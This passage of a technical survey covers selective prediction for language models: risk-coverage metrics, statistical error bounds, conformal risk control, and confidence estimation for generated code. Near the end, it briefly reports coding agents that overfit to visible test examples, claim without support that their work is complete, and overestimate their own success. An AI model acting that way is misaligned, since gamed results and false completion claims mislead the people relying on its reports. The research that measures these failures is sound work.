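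Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, assume that endorsing an unsupported scientific claim does more harm than rejecting a sound one. If the first error carried a penalty of 4 points and the second a penalty of 1, a system would need a confidence of 0.8 to endorse a claim and 0.5 to reject it. Their system instead handles the difference through its rules. It splits a claim into conditions and checks each against the evidence. It rejects the claim if the evidence contradicts even one essential condition, but endorses it only if the evidence supports all of them. It then uses a single confidence threshold to decide whether to give the verdict. Accuracy varied little across six language models, while withholding low-confidence verdicts cut the error rate substantially at moderate coverage.

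A developer could also put the threshold in the prompt and let the model decide, but *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests caution. With no stated threshold, Gemma 27B was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 39%, which would suit a user for whom a wrong answer is only 0.63 times as bad as a right answer is good. With a stated threshold, the model gave its own confidence about two-thirds of the weight it should have. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow a confidence target in the prompt, after an earlier method failed to produce different behaviour at different targets. Comparing the confidence score with the threshold outside the model avoids relying on the model to apply the threshold correctly.

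### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Researchers often reduce the risk-coverage curve to the area under it, AURC, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage $k$:

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 \text{risk}(k)\, dk.$$

With ties broken at random, the hundred-answer example has an AURC of 0.235. A random ranking would have an expected AURC of 0.34, the overall error rate. A perfect ranking would have 0.066 rather than zero, because the 34 wrong answers are still counted when the system answers everything. The area therefore depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so a more accurate model can have a smaller area even if it is worse at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones.

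*Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives an equivalent formula in which each error has a weight of $-\ln u$, where $u$ is the share of answers with a higher score. An error with 1% of the answers above it has a weight of 4.6, and one in the middle of the ranking has 0.69. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) objects that a few confident errors can then dominate the result. It replaces selective risk with the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. For an overall error rate $e$, the new area is

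$$\text{AUGRC} = e\left[(1-e)(1-\text{AUROC}) + \frac{e}{2}\right],$$

or 0.129 in the example. The older weighting still makes sense for someone who will only ever accept the most confident tenth of the answers.

A deployed system runs at one threshold, so a buyer should look at the curve near the coverage they intend to use. As in the tests of TruthRL, a fair comparison of two systems needs matched coverage, because selective risk depends on how much a system answers. In the example, it ranges from 0.20 to 0.34 for a single system. A buyer can also fix the risk and compare coverage. If the curves cross, the better system depends on the coverage or risk chosen.

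### How far to trust an observed error rate

The fifty most confident answers in the example contain ten errors, but another fifty from the same model might easily contain seven or thirteen. A guarantee puts an upper limit on the true error rate, with a stated probability $\delta$ that the limit is wrong. If the user fixed the threshold before looking at the labels, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit for $m$ accepted answers with an observed error rate of $\hat{r}$:

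$$\hat{r} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} = 0.20 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{100}} \approx 0.37.$$

At 95% confidence, the user can promise an error rate below 0.37, not 0.20.

The Clopper–Pearson bound is tighter because it uses the exact binomial probabilities. It is the error rate at which ten or fewer errors in fifty answers would have only a 5% chance, which is about 0.32. Both bounds tighten slowly as the sample grows. With an observed error rate of 0.20, lowering the Hoeffding upper bound to 0.25 takes about 600 accepted answers, or 1,200 labelled questions at 50% coverage.

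Confirming a strict limit on the error rate requires a minimum number of accepted answers, even if the model makes no mistakes. If the true error rate were 10%, 28 accepted answers would all be correct slightly more than 5% of the time, so 28 are too few to establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%. That takes 29 answers without an error, and a 1% limit takes 299.

### Why searching for a threshold needs a correction

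Users usually want the loosest threshold that meets their limit, so they test several. Suppose twenty thresholds are all slightly too loose, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Real tests use mostly the same answers, which lowers this chance, but picking a threshold because it passed still favours those that passed by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With a hundred thresholds, the Hoeffding limit in the example rises from 0.37 to 0.48.

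Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search to keep the number of tests small. Their algorithm sorts the labelled examples by confidence and tests the middle threshold, then tries a looser one if that passes or a stricter one if it fails. Five thousand examples take 13 steps, so each step uses the exact binomial bound with $\delta/13$. They set $\delta$ to 0.001. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those answers wrong. On the harder CIFAR-100, coverage was only 21.3% with a limit of 2%. The coverage lost to a strict limit depends heavily on how well the model does the task.

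*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each threshold as a separate hypothesis that the risk is too high, and keeps the thresholds for which the data reject it. The tests can use a Bonferroni correction, but testing in a fixed order avoids having to divide $\delta$ among the thresholds. The procedure starts with a strict threshold, loosens it one step at a time and stops at the first failure. It can approve an unsafe threshold only by passing the first unsafe one in the order, which has probability at most $\delta$. The user must choose the order without looking at the labels. The procedure needs only a score and a mark for each answer, so it works for programs as well as text.

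In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues use much the same rule for question answering with language models. They accept a threshold only if every stricter one also passes, and argue that this makes a Bonferroni correction unnecessary. Taken literally, the rule would reject every threshold, because the strictest one accepts a single answer, and one right answer only limits the error rate to 95%. The search therefore has to begin at a threshold that accepts enough answers to have a chance of passing. In an image experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues leave out thresholds that accept fewer than 25 answers.

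### Conformal risk control

Conformal prediction comes from a different line of work. It returns a set of possible answers and makes the set large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the idea to other kinds of error. For $n$ calibration examples with losses between 0 and 1, they choose the loosest setting $\lambda$ whose average loss $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ satisfies

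$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The second term allows for the next example having the worst possible loss. The expected loss on that example is then at most $\alpha$, provided that no example's loss rises as the setting becomes stricter.

The share of all questions that get a wrong answer meets this condition. In the hundred-answer example, a cutoff of 0.95 gives ten wrong answers in a hundred questions, so the left side is 11/101 and the user could set $\alpha$ at 11%. Because this limit applies to all questions, including those the model doesn't answer, at 50% coverage it permits errors in 22% of the answers given.

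Selective risk doesn't meet the condition. If one of a system's ten answers is wrong and a stricter threshold withholds a correct one, the error rate rises from 10% to 11%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the formula can fail by almost any amount when the condition isn't met. They suggest replacing each loss with its highest value at any stricter setting, which works if the losses almost meet the condition.

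This repair is useless for selective risk. The usual loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and $\alpha$ for an abstention, so its average is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the selective risk is at most $\alpha$. After the repair, the loss for a right answer is also $\alpha$, because some stricter threshold would withhold that answer. The average can then never fall below $\alpha$, and the system ends up answering nothing. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also describes a milder repair, which changes only the average loss but drops the allowance for a small sample.

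*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) covers selective risk directly. The user picks the loosest threshold whose observed risk meets a limit tightened by an amount that depends on how far the threshold would move if one example were removed. When a score ranks answers well, the threshold hardly moves. In a test on ImageNet photographs with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated adjustment was only 0.006. Accuracy was just below 90% without it and slightly above with it. Learn then Test was much more conservative. The adjustment is estimated by resampling the calibration data, and nobody has yet proved a guarantee for that estimate.

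Learn then Test is more cautious partly because it gives a stronger guarantee. In that test, it guaranteed a 90% probability that the threshold chosen from the calibration set at hand would keep the risk within the limit. Conformal risk control only limits the average risk over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn. In a 2022 tumour-detection experiment with a limit of 10% on missed tumour pixels, conformal risk control missed an average of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so nearly half of the splits probably exceeded the limit. A hospital that calibrates once and then uses the threshold for a year would have good reason to want the stronger guarantee.

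### What the guarantees don't cover

All of these methods rely on future questions coming from the same source as the calibration questions. Suppose the system in the hundred-answer example accepts the top two confidence levels, and the mix of accepted answers changes from 50 and 30 to 30 and 50. Selective risk rises from 0.275 to 0.325, even though the model's accuracy at each level has not changed.

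The limit is also an average, and a single answer's chance of being wrong can be far from it. With those two levels accepted, 27.5% of the answers are wrong overall, but 40% of those at the lower level are. Answers that only just clear the threshold are usually the least reliable that a user sees.

Faulty labels can make a guarantee either too cautious or unsafe. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped calibration labels for Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge science questions. With a 10% error limit, flipping 5% of the labels reduced coverage from 84.9% to 56.6%, and flipping 10% reduced it to 8.5%. Coverage fell because most accepted answers are right, so random flips mostly turn right answers into apparent errors.

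Salem and colleagues conclude that label noise makes the system more conservative, not less safe. This is true when labels are flipped at random, but not when the grader is lenient. If a grader marked four of the ten wrong answers at the top level of the hundred-answer example as correct, the measured error rate would be 0.12, while the true rate would still be 0.20.

### Separate thresholds for groups

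A system can meet its overall limit while making far too many errors on one subject or for one group of users. Salem and colleagues tested this by sorting the ARC-Challenge questions into easy, medium and hard. They calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers of each, then made half of the test questions hard and only a sixth easy. With an error limit of 10%, they counted how often the measured error rate went over it in 500 random trials:

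| Model | One threshold | One threshold per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

They had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have built the failure into the test. When they used another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still went over the limit in 31% to 39% of trials, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds.

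The full method arranges the groups in a hierarchy. It first tests each question against the threshold of its most specific group, then moves to broader groups if the question fails or the specific group had too little data to set a threshold. A Bonferroni correction covers all the groups together. With no shift in the questions, the method cut the share of trials over the limit from 11% to 0% for Qwen and from 9% to 0% for Llama. Coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama. Qwen's error rate was then 1.8%, far below the 10% the user had accepted, which means that much of the lost coverage was not needed to meet the limit.

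Salem and colleagues compared the hierarchy with a single threshold set to answer the same share of questions, looking at the group with the most violations. Under the shift toward hard questions, that group went over the limit in 1.0% of trials for Qwen and 1.4% for Llama with either method. The hierarchy was somewhat safer only for Gemma (5.4% against 8.6%). For the two better models, the safety came from answering fewer questions. The hierarchy does add a way to find a safe coverage from the calibration data, since a user with one threshold wouldn't know how far to tighten it.

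Without a shift, the single threshold still exceeded the error limit in 11% of cases, although the procedure was supposed to fail in at most 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the looseness of the Clopper–Pearson bound on a small sample, but a loose bound should make violations rarer. A more likely cause is that the procedure tests 100 thresholds and picks the loosest one that passes, without correcting for the multiple tests. Sampling noise in the test sets, which had only about 586 questions each, would also push some measured error rates over the limit. Salem and colleagues call the procedure conformal risk control, although it uses a binomial bound instead of the 2022 formula.

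Guaranteeing an error limit for each group takes a lot of data. A 10% limit requires at least 29 accepted answers per group, and more with a Bonferroni correction. More data does not help if the model is too weak. On the harder test MMLU-Pro, Qwen and Gemma got more than 56% of the questions wrong, and no threshold with useful coverage met the limit.

### Stopping partway through the reasoning

Davidov and colleagues developed a method that can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. They derive the cutoff from rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $r$ for an abstention. The system stops at the first token where the estimated probability of success drops below $r$. This is equivalent to the penalty rule that scores a right answer 1, a wrong one $-c$ and an abstention 0. Adding $c$ to each of those scores and dividing by $1+c$ gives 1, 0 and $c/(1+c)$, so an error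 penalty of 2 corresponds to $r = 2/3$.

The estimate comes from a probe on the model's hidden states. To train it, Davidov and colleagues had the model write complete solutions, then labelled every position in each solution according to whether the final answer was right. The probe adds very little computation.

They tested two models on OlympiadBench, a set of competition maths problems. The table shows accuracy on the problems that each system still answered at 10% coverage, using the best of the earlier methods in each column:

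| Model | No abstention | Decide from the question | Decide after 100 tokens | Check every token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Checking every token was better at every level of coverage, though the gains were smaller on the easier problems of GSM8K. It also saved most of the computation that deciding from the question alone would have saved: 63% to 86% of it at 90% coverage, and 92% to 95% at 10% coverage. A probe trained on one of the two maths sets worked well on the other. The main comparison doesn't include a score taken from the finished answer, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy a user loses by stopping early.

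Stopping as soon as the estimate falls below $r$ isn't always the best decision. Suppose $r$ is 2/3 and the current estimate is 0.6, but the next few steps will raise it to 0.9 or lower it to 0.3 with equal probability. Stopping now gives a reward of 0.67. Waiting, and then abstaining only if the estimate has dropped, gives an expected reward of (0.9 + 0.67)/2, or about 0.78, ignoring the extra computation. Davidov and colleagues allow for such recoveries in their comparison with fixed stopping points. They prove that their rule is the best possible only when the model solves problems as well as any model could, and no real model meets that condition.

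Calibration matters here in the same way as for finished answers. To reach a chosen coverage, the developer sets the cutoff from the probe's scores on held-out problems, so the probe only needs to rank problems well. In the tests, the share of problems withheld was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. If the user sets $r$ from actual costs, the probe's probabilities must be calibrated, and Davidov and colleagues found that their calibration could be improved. Neither method guarantees an error rate. A developer could get such a guarantee by running the whole system on labelled problems at several cutoffs and applying Learn then Test to the results.

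### Rechecking a threshold in use

Changing the prompt can invalidate a threshold even if the model and the questions stay the same. Salem and colleagues calibrated a threshold for Qwen3-4B with an ordinary prompt, then switched to one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Under the old threshold, the error rate rose from 7.3% to 20.3%, twice the limit. Recalibrating with the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell to 36.0%. A third prompt, in formal academic language, had little effect. There is no obvious way to tell in advance which rewording will matter, so it is safer to test all of them.

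Coverage is easy to monitor because measuring it requires no labels. A sudden change is a good reason to investigate, but monitoring coverage can't replace checking answers. After the switch to step-by-step reasoning, the error rate nearly tripled even though coverage fell from 86.9% to 67.4%, a drop that might look like extra caution.

Each new version or compressed copy of a model needs a new threshold. When Salem and colleagues stored the models' weights in 4 bits instead of 16 and recalibrated, error rates stayed below 10%, but coverage fell from 84.9% to 75.6% for Qwen and from 29.4% to 5.8% for Gemma. They didn't test the old thresholds on the compressed models.

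A few hundred new labels may be enough to recalibrate for new users or subjects. With a threshold set on MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 28.8% of the ARC-Challenge questions. Calibrating on ARC-Challenge itself gave no usable threshold with 25 labelled questions, but it raised coverage to 55.9% with 100 and 70.4% with 500. If the questions are the same but the new users have more to lose from an error, the corrected confidences still hold, and the operator only needs to recalculate the threshold, $c/(1+c)$.

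Between such changes, an operator can occasionally label a random sample of accepted answers. With 200 answers and a limit of 10%, twelve errors or fewer would confirm with 95% confidence that the error rate is below the limit, and 28 or more would be strong evidence that it is above. A count in between means more labels are needed. Frequent checks, like trying many thresholds, raise the chance of a misleading result. If the true error rate were exactly at the limit, weekly tests at the 5% level would raise two or three false alarms a year. Labelling some of the withheld answers is also useful, because the accepted ones can't show that the model has improved and the threshold is now stricter than it needs to be.

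## Confidence in generated code

Rechecking a threshold requires a steady supply of labelled answers, which take a lot of work to produce if a person has to read each one. With code, a computer can do most of the labelling by running the generated program on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the expected ones. Two programs that share no lines can both pass, and no judge has to decide whether they mean the same thing.

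### What counts as correct

A program that passes its tests may still fail on an input nobody tested. MBPP, a widely used set of beginners' Python problems, has only three tests per problem, so researchers now often use HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions of HumanEval and MBPP with stronger tests. Some tests are also flaky, meaning they can pass or fail on the same code depending on the network or the order in which they run. The main alternative to testing is exact match, which accepts code only if it is identical to what a programmer originally wrote, and so rejects every correct program written differently.

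Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, checked whether single lines that GPT-3.5 had filled in for real Python projects passed all the tests and whether they matched the original. About 33% passed and 24% matched. The researchers report that roughly half of the passing lines didn't match, and that 6.89% of the matching lines failed because of flaky tests. These figures are inconsistent. If only 6.89% of the matching lines failed, about a third of the passing lines differed from the original, not half. For half to differ, more than a quarter of the matching lines must have failed. Either way, exact match rejects a large share of the lines that pass the tests.

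Exact match and flaky tests mark some correct code as wrong, so they make a model look more overconfident than it is. Weak tests, like lenient graders, accept some wrong code, so they make the model look less overconfident than it is, and its true error rate can exceed a guaranteed limit.

### A baseline from older models

Spiess and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2-16B on three tasks: writing a function from a description, filling in a missing line, and repairing a one-line bug. The confidence scores were the average token probability, the probability of the whole output, a stated percentage, and the probability of "true" when the model judged its own code. They also tried the length of the output as a baseline. These are the results for GPT-3.5, with ECE in the last four columns:

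| Task and dataset | Problems | Correct | Average token | Whole output | "True" | Stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function, HumanEval | 164 | 64.6% | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Function, MBPP | 880 | 72.0% | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Line, DyPyBench | 1,988 | 33.2% | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Repair, Defects4J | 120 | 19.2% | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Repair, ManySStuBs4J | 3,000 | 20.3% | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.53 |

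The last dataset has no tests, so its labels come from exact match.

Most of the variation in the table comes from task difficulty. The average token probability was around 0.8 to 0.9 on every dataset, which is somewhat overconfident when 72% of the programs pass and severely overconfident when 19% do. The probability of a whole function was close to zero, so on MBPP its ECE nearly equals the accuracy. The "true" score seems to have been fairly low on every dataset, which happened to match the low success rate on the repair tasks. Across all three models, the ECE of the two token-based scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.73.

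Almost none of the raw scores beat a constant forecast. The best skill score in the comparison was 0.05, and most were negative. On HumanEval, the length of GPT-3.5's output had a skill score of −0.03, compared with −0.18 for its average token probability.

Completed lines of code with an average token probability above 90% passed their tests only 52% of the time. One such line, in a method for clearing scheduled jobs, averaged 91% and contained a bug. The models were well calibrated at predicting the next token, but a likely line of code can still be wrong.

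### What Platt scaling repaired

Spiess and colleagues then applied Platt scaling, each time fitting it on four-fifths of the data and testing it on the rest. Mean ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.03. Part of that drop came from moving uninformative scores to the overall pass rate, which lowers ECE without helping to tell correct code from incorrect code. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse", and much the same happened with Jais on the Arabic questions. Stated confidence is a clear example, since its skill after scaling was at most 0.02 on every dataset.

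Some scores contained useful information. For line completion, the token-based scores reached a skill of 0.07 to 0.09 in all three models, while the self-judgements stayed at zero. On HumanEval, scaling raised the skill of GPT-3.5's whole-output probability from −1.70 to 0.15, so this score had been ranking the programs fairly well even though it was very inaccurate when read as a percentage. On the repair tasks, skill after scaling was at most 0.05.

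The fitted curve could need more than 64 labelled examples to become useful, and it kept improving into the hundreds. It also worked only on tasks similar to the one it was fitted on. Moving a curve for GPT-3.5's "true" score between HumanEval and MBPP lowered the average skill only from 0.14 to 0.12. Moving a curve for the whole-output probability from line completion to function writing lowered the skill from 0.12 to −1.28 and raised the ECE from 0.08 to 0.54. Functions are longer than lines, so their total probability is lower, and a curve fitted on lines therefore assigns them lower confidence.

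Researchers also showed GPT-3.5 five earlier completions, each marked right or wrong, before asking it to judge a new one. Random examples didn't help, but similar ones, found with the keyword-search method BM25, raised the skill score from −0.15 to 0.08. With Platt scaling in both cases, the increase was from 0 to 0.15. For comparison, Germany's weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast. Similar completions may often come from the same project, so part of the gain could reflect how often that project's code passes its tests, but a developer's tool could use that information too.

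### Confident failures in open models

The models in that study are old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested four open code models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder. They computed 17 confidence scores for the generated programs from token probabilities, differences between the texts of several samples, and another language model's assessment. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the best score for each model had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70, and the same score was not always best.

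Selective prediction raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it sharply in others. On MBPP+, accepting only the quarter of Qwen's programs with the highest average token probability raised accuracy from 65.9% to 80.0%, but the same rule lowered OpenCoder's accuracy from 71.2% to 67.4%. On BigCodeBench, which has harder tasks that use many software libraries, CodeLlama and Qwen assigned higher confidence to programs that failed than to programs that passed. None of the most confident 10% of either model's programs passed, whereas a random selection of the same size would have included about seven passing programs for CodeLlama and about nine for Qwen.

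The BigCodeBench result calls for some caution. Qwen solved only 8.2% of these tasks, compared with 20.6% for DeepSeek-Coder, even though the two models were about equal on the other benchmarks. Many of Qwen's failures may therefore have shared a cause, such as a formatting error, which a model could easily repeat with high confidence.

Recalibration greatly improved Brier scores, but the resulting confidence was little or no better than always stating the model's success rate. On BigCodeBench, Platt scaling cut the Brier score of CodeLlama's average token probability from 0.856 to 0.061. But the model solves 6.5% of the tasks, and always stating 6.5% also gives 0.061. On MBPP+, no model had a skill score above 0.041, where 0 means no improvement over such a constant forecast and 1 is perfect.

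*When to Answer and When to Defer* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026), a shorter paper, reports a better result from a version of Platt scaling that gives wrong answers more weight. This version lowered DeepSeek-Coder's Brier score on MBPP+ to 0.162, while ordinary Platt scaling reached 0.224, the same as a constant forecast. It is hard to see where the extra information would come from, because both methods fit the same kind of curve to a confidence score. The paper mainly proposes systems that pass doubtful code to other tools, such as program analysers, instead of just withholding it.

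Instruction tuning raised the models' confidence in their incorrect programs. OpenCoder's average token probability on failing MBPP+ programs rose from 0.869 to 0.922, with no clear change in how well this probability separated failing programs from passing ones. For DeepSeek-Coder, the separation improved from an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.57, which is still poor.

Rathnasuriya and Yang also told the models to write "I don't know" unless they were more than 95% confident. In their example, when asked for a program that checks whether a number is a difference of two squares, OpenCoder wrote one that checks for a sum of two squares. They say the other models behaved the same way but give no counts, so this is weaker evidence than the rest of the study.

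### Comparing what the programs do

None of those 17 scores involves running the code. Running sampled programs on the same inputs can show which ones behave alike, so they can be grouped without a language model to judge their meaning. This requires no expected outputs, because it only checks whether the programs agree.

He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, sample ten programs and run each on ten inputs. Programs with identical results on every input form a group. The distance $d_{ij}$ between groups $i$ and $j$ is roughly the share of inputs on which their results differ, with partial penalties when both crash. If the user sees a program from group $s$, and $p_i$ is the share of samples in group $i$, the uncertainty is

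$$\text{DSDE} = \sum_{i \neq s} p_i\, d_{si}.$$

Suppose six of the ten programs behave like the one shown, three differ from it on one of ten inputs, and one differs on every input. The uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.13. If the three also differed on every input, the uncertainty would be 0.40. Semantic entropy would be 0.90 in both cases, as in the Suez Canal example, because it depends only on group sizes.

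These are the AUROC values on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. DiffTrust is an earlier method that also runs the programs:

| Model | Correct | DSDE | DiffTrust | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 30.8% | 0.844 | 0.669 | 0.605 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.2% | 0.844 | 0.534 | 0.607 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 60.5% | 0.808 | 0.688 | 0.639 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.7% | 0.825 | 0.606 | 0.687 |

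The results are strong, and they hold for a model that solves most of the problems. But the comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, the share of programs that behave exactly like the one shown. Without it, we can't tell how much of the performance comes from measuring distance and how much from running the code.

These tests used altered versions of the benchmark's own test inputs, which a user with a new problem wouldn't have. When He and colleagues instead generated inputs from the function's interface and description, the AUROC for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.844 to 0.787. With the altered benchmark inputs, three programs and three inputs were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.783, taking about two seconds per problem. On BigCodeBench, where valid programs can give different outputs, they had to group programs by whether the results met the specification, and the AUROC was only 0.668.

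Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Code-MUE*, use far more samples. They run 100 programs on up to 20 inputs, half of them boundary cases such as zero or an empty list and half written by a language model. Let $W_{ij}$ be the share of inputs on which programs $i$ and $j$ behave identically, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ be the eigenvalues of the matrix $W/N$. The uncertainty is

$$U = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \lambda_k \ln \lambda_k.$$

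If the programs form groups that never agree with each other, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares, and $U$ is semantic entropy divided by its maximum. A 60–30–10 split gives 0.90/4.61, or about 0.20. When two groups agree on some inputs, $U$ is lower.

Ren and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks. Their headline result is a rank correlation of −0.987 between uncertainty and pass rate, for GPT-4.1-mini on HumanEval. The paper defines the pass rate as a yes-or-no mark for one program, but a correlation that strong suggests it is the share of the 100 sampled programs that pass. Much of the correlation would then be automatic, because if 95 of 100 programs are correct, at least those 95 should agree with each other.

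Their AUROC values ranged from 0.54 to 0.92 and beat the other methods in 26 of 32 comparisons. They measure something different from those of He and colleagues, because a problem counts as solved if any of the 100 programs passes, even if the one a user would see is wrong. The agreement matrix can also help choose which program to show. On problems with at least one correct sample, picking the most central program in the matrix often had a success rate above 80%.

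Although Code-MUE runs the generated code, it can't detect an error that every sample repeats. One HumanEval problem asks for the even digits between two numbers, but DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B consistently returned even integers, including 10 and 12. The uncertainty was only 0.05, even though the pass rate was zero. Code-MUE can also overestimate uncertainty. On another problem, the model wrote a correct but very slow program that kept exceeding the time limit. The uncertainty was high because Code-MUE never counts two timeouts as agreement.

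### Refusing a task

Agreement between programs can also determine whether a model should attempt a task at all. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, define the risk of a task as the chance that $k$ attempts all fail. If $c$ of $n$ sampled programs are correct, the estimate is

$$H@k = \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Suppose a model samples ten programs for each of two tasks and is allowed three attempts at each. If four of the ten programs are correct for the first task and three for the second, the risk that all three attempts fail is 20/120, or 0.17, for the first and 35/120, or 0.29, for the second. At the usual limit of 0.2, the model should attempt the first task and refuse the second.

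A new task has no reliable tests, so the CodeRefuser system has the model write some. It uses them only to group programs by behaviour, then refuses if no group is large enough or if the entropy over groups is too high. Poor test inputs can create false disagreement. For example, three correct Fibonacci programs may treat a negative input differently because the task doesn't specify what should happen. CodeRefuser therefore discards inputs that crash many programs or produce widely scattered outputs. It sets its thresholds with the Learn then Test method, using tasks that have reliable tests.

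DeepSeek-Coder-33B was right to refuse 72% of the HumanEval tasks it refused, compared with 49% for the best earlier method. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, discarding bad inputs raised this figure from 44% to 73%, but the system still refused fewer than half of the tasks it should have. On MBPP, the system met the risk limit by refusing 30% of tasks, while using a threshold on token probabilities required refusing more than 80%.

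The guarantee limits only the average risk over all tasks, counting a refused task as zero risk. If the system refuses 30% of tasks under a limit of 0.2, the average risk among the tasks it accepts could be as high as 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The guarantee also assumes that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. Zhou and colleagues found no significant decline when they calibrated on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, but for Qwen the share of justified refusals fell from 73% to 41%.

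### Keeping part of a program

A program with one doubtful expression may still be worth keeping. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation*, remove the doubtful part and leave a hole for a programmer to fill. Their method, RisCoSet, works on the program's syntax tree, which breaks the code down into nested parts such as loops, conditions and variable names. If $q_v$ is the probability the model gave to part $v$, the method removes as few parts as it can while the remaining ones satisfy

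$$\sum_{v\ \text{kept}} -\ln q_v \le \lambda.$$

A smaller $\lambda$ removes more code. The researchers use Learn then Test to choose the largest $\lambda$ that keeps the share of partial programs that can't be completed correctly at or below $\alpha$, with 90% confidence. Different programs can solve the same task, so during calibration they sample 20 more programs per task and count a partial program as good if it fits any correct one.

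An empty program would always satisfy this guarantee, so methods should be judged by how much code they keep. With $\alpha$ at 0.15 on MBPP, RisCoSet removed 24.5% less code than the best earlier method. Another version skips some test runs during calibration and so tolerates a few wrong labels. It still had to remove 72% of the parts to guarantee that 85.5% of partial programs could be completed, but only 3% when the guarantee was lowered to 63%.

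### Coding agents that predict their own success

A coding agent edits files, runs commands and may work for hours, so it has far more evidence about its own work, and more ways to fail, than a model that writes one function. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated the chance of success before, during and after a task. GPT-5.2 Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%, and all of them overestimated their success. In one case, the average forecast was 77% and the success rate was 22%.

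Seeing the work in progress can raise confidence without good reason. In the paper's opening example, the estimate is 72% before the agent writes any code, because the error message seems to point directly to the problem. It rises to 78% once the agent has a diagnosis and a plan. Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs, rather than whether the solution was right, gave the best calibration. That fits the finding that considering alternative answers reduces overconfidence on factual questions.

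An agent can also run tests, but passing them is weak evidence that the code is correct if the tests aren't thorough. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build or improve other agents using a few example cases, and the results had to pass hidden cases to be accepted. None came close to meeting all the requirements of the 25 tasks. Common failures included fitting the solution to the visible examples and claiming without support that the work was complete.

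## Predicting correctness from hidden states

Comparing the behavior of sampled programs requires several finished programs, but a probe can predict from hidden states whether the model's answer will be right. P(IK) was an early related method, but it required fine-tuning the whole model, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged. Davidov and colleagues used such a probe to stop failing solutions early.

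### Training a probe

A linear probe turns a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ into a probability,

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b),$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ has one weight for each number in the hidden state and $b$ is a shift. To train it, a researcher runs the model on many questions, stores the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and labels each one by whether the finished answer passed its tests. A standard optimiser then finds the $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ with the lowest log loss.

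To predict success before the model answers, researchers usually read the last token of the prompt, because its hidden state can draw on the whole question. For finished answers there are more choices, and the best one depends on the model. In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) trained probes on solutions to MBPP problems and tested them on HumanEval. The last token of the whole reply worked best for DeepSeek Coder and Magicoder, but the last token of the code worked best for Code Llama. The final layer was far better than the first in Magicoder, while the layer hardly mattered in DeepSeek Coder. Their method, AutoProbe, learns how much weight to give each layer and position.

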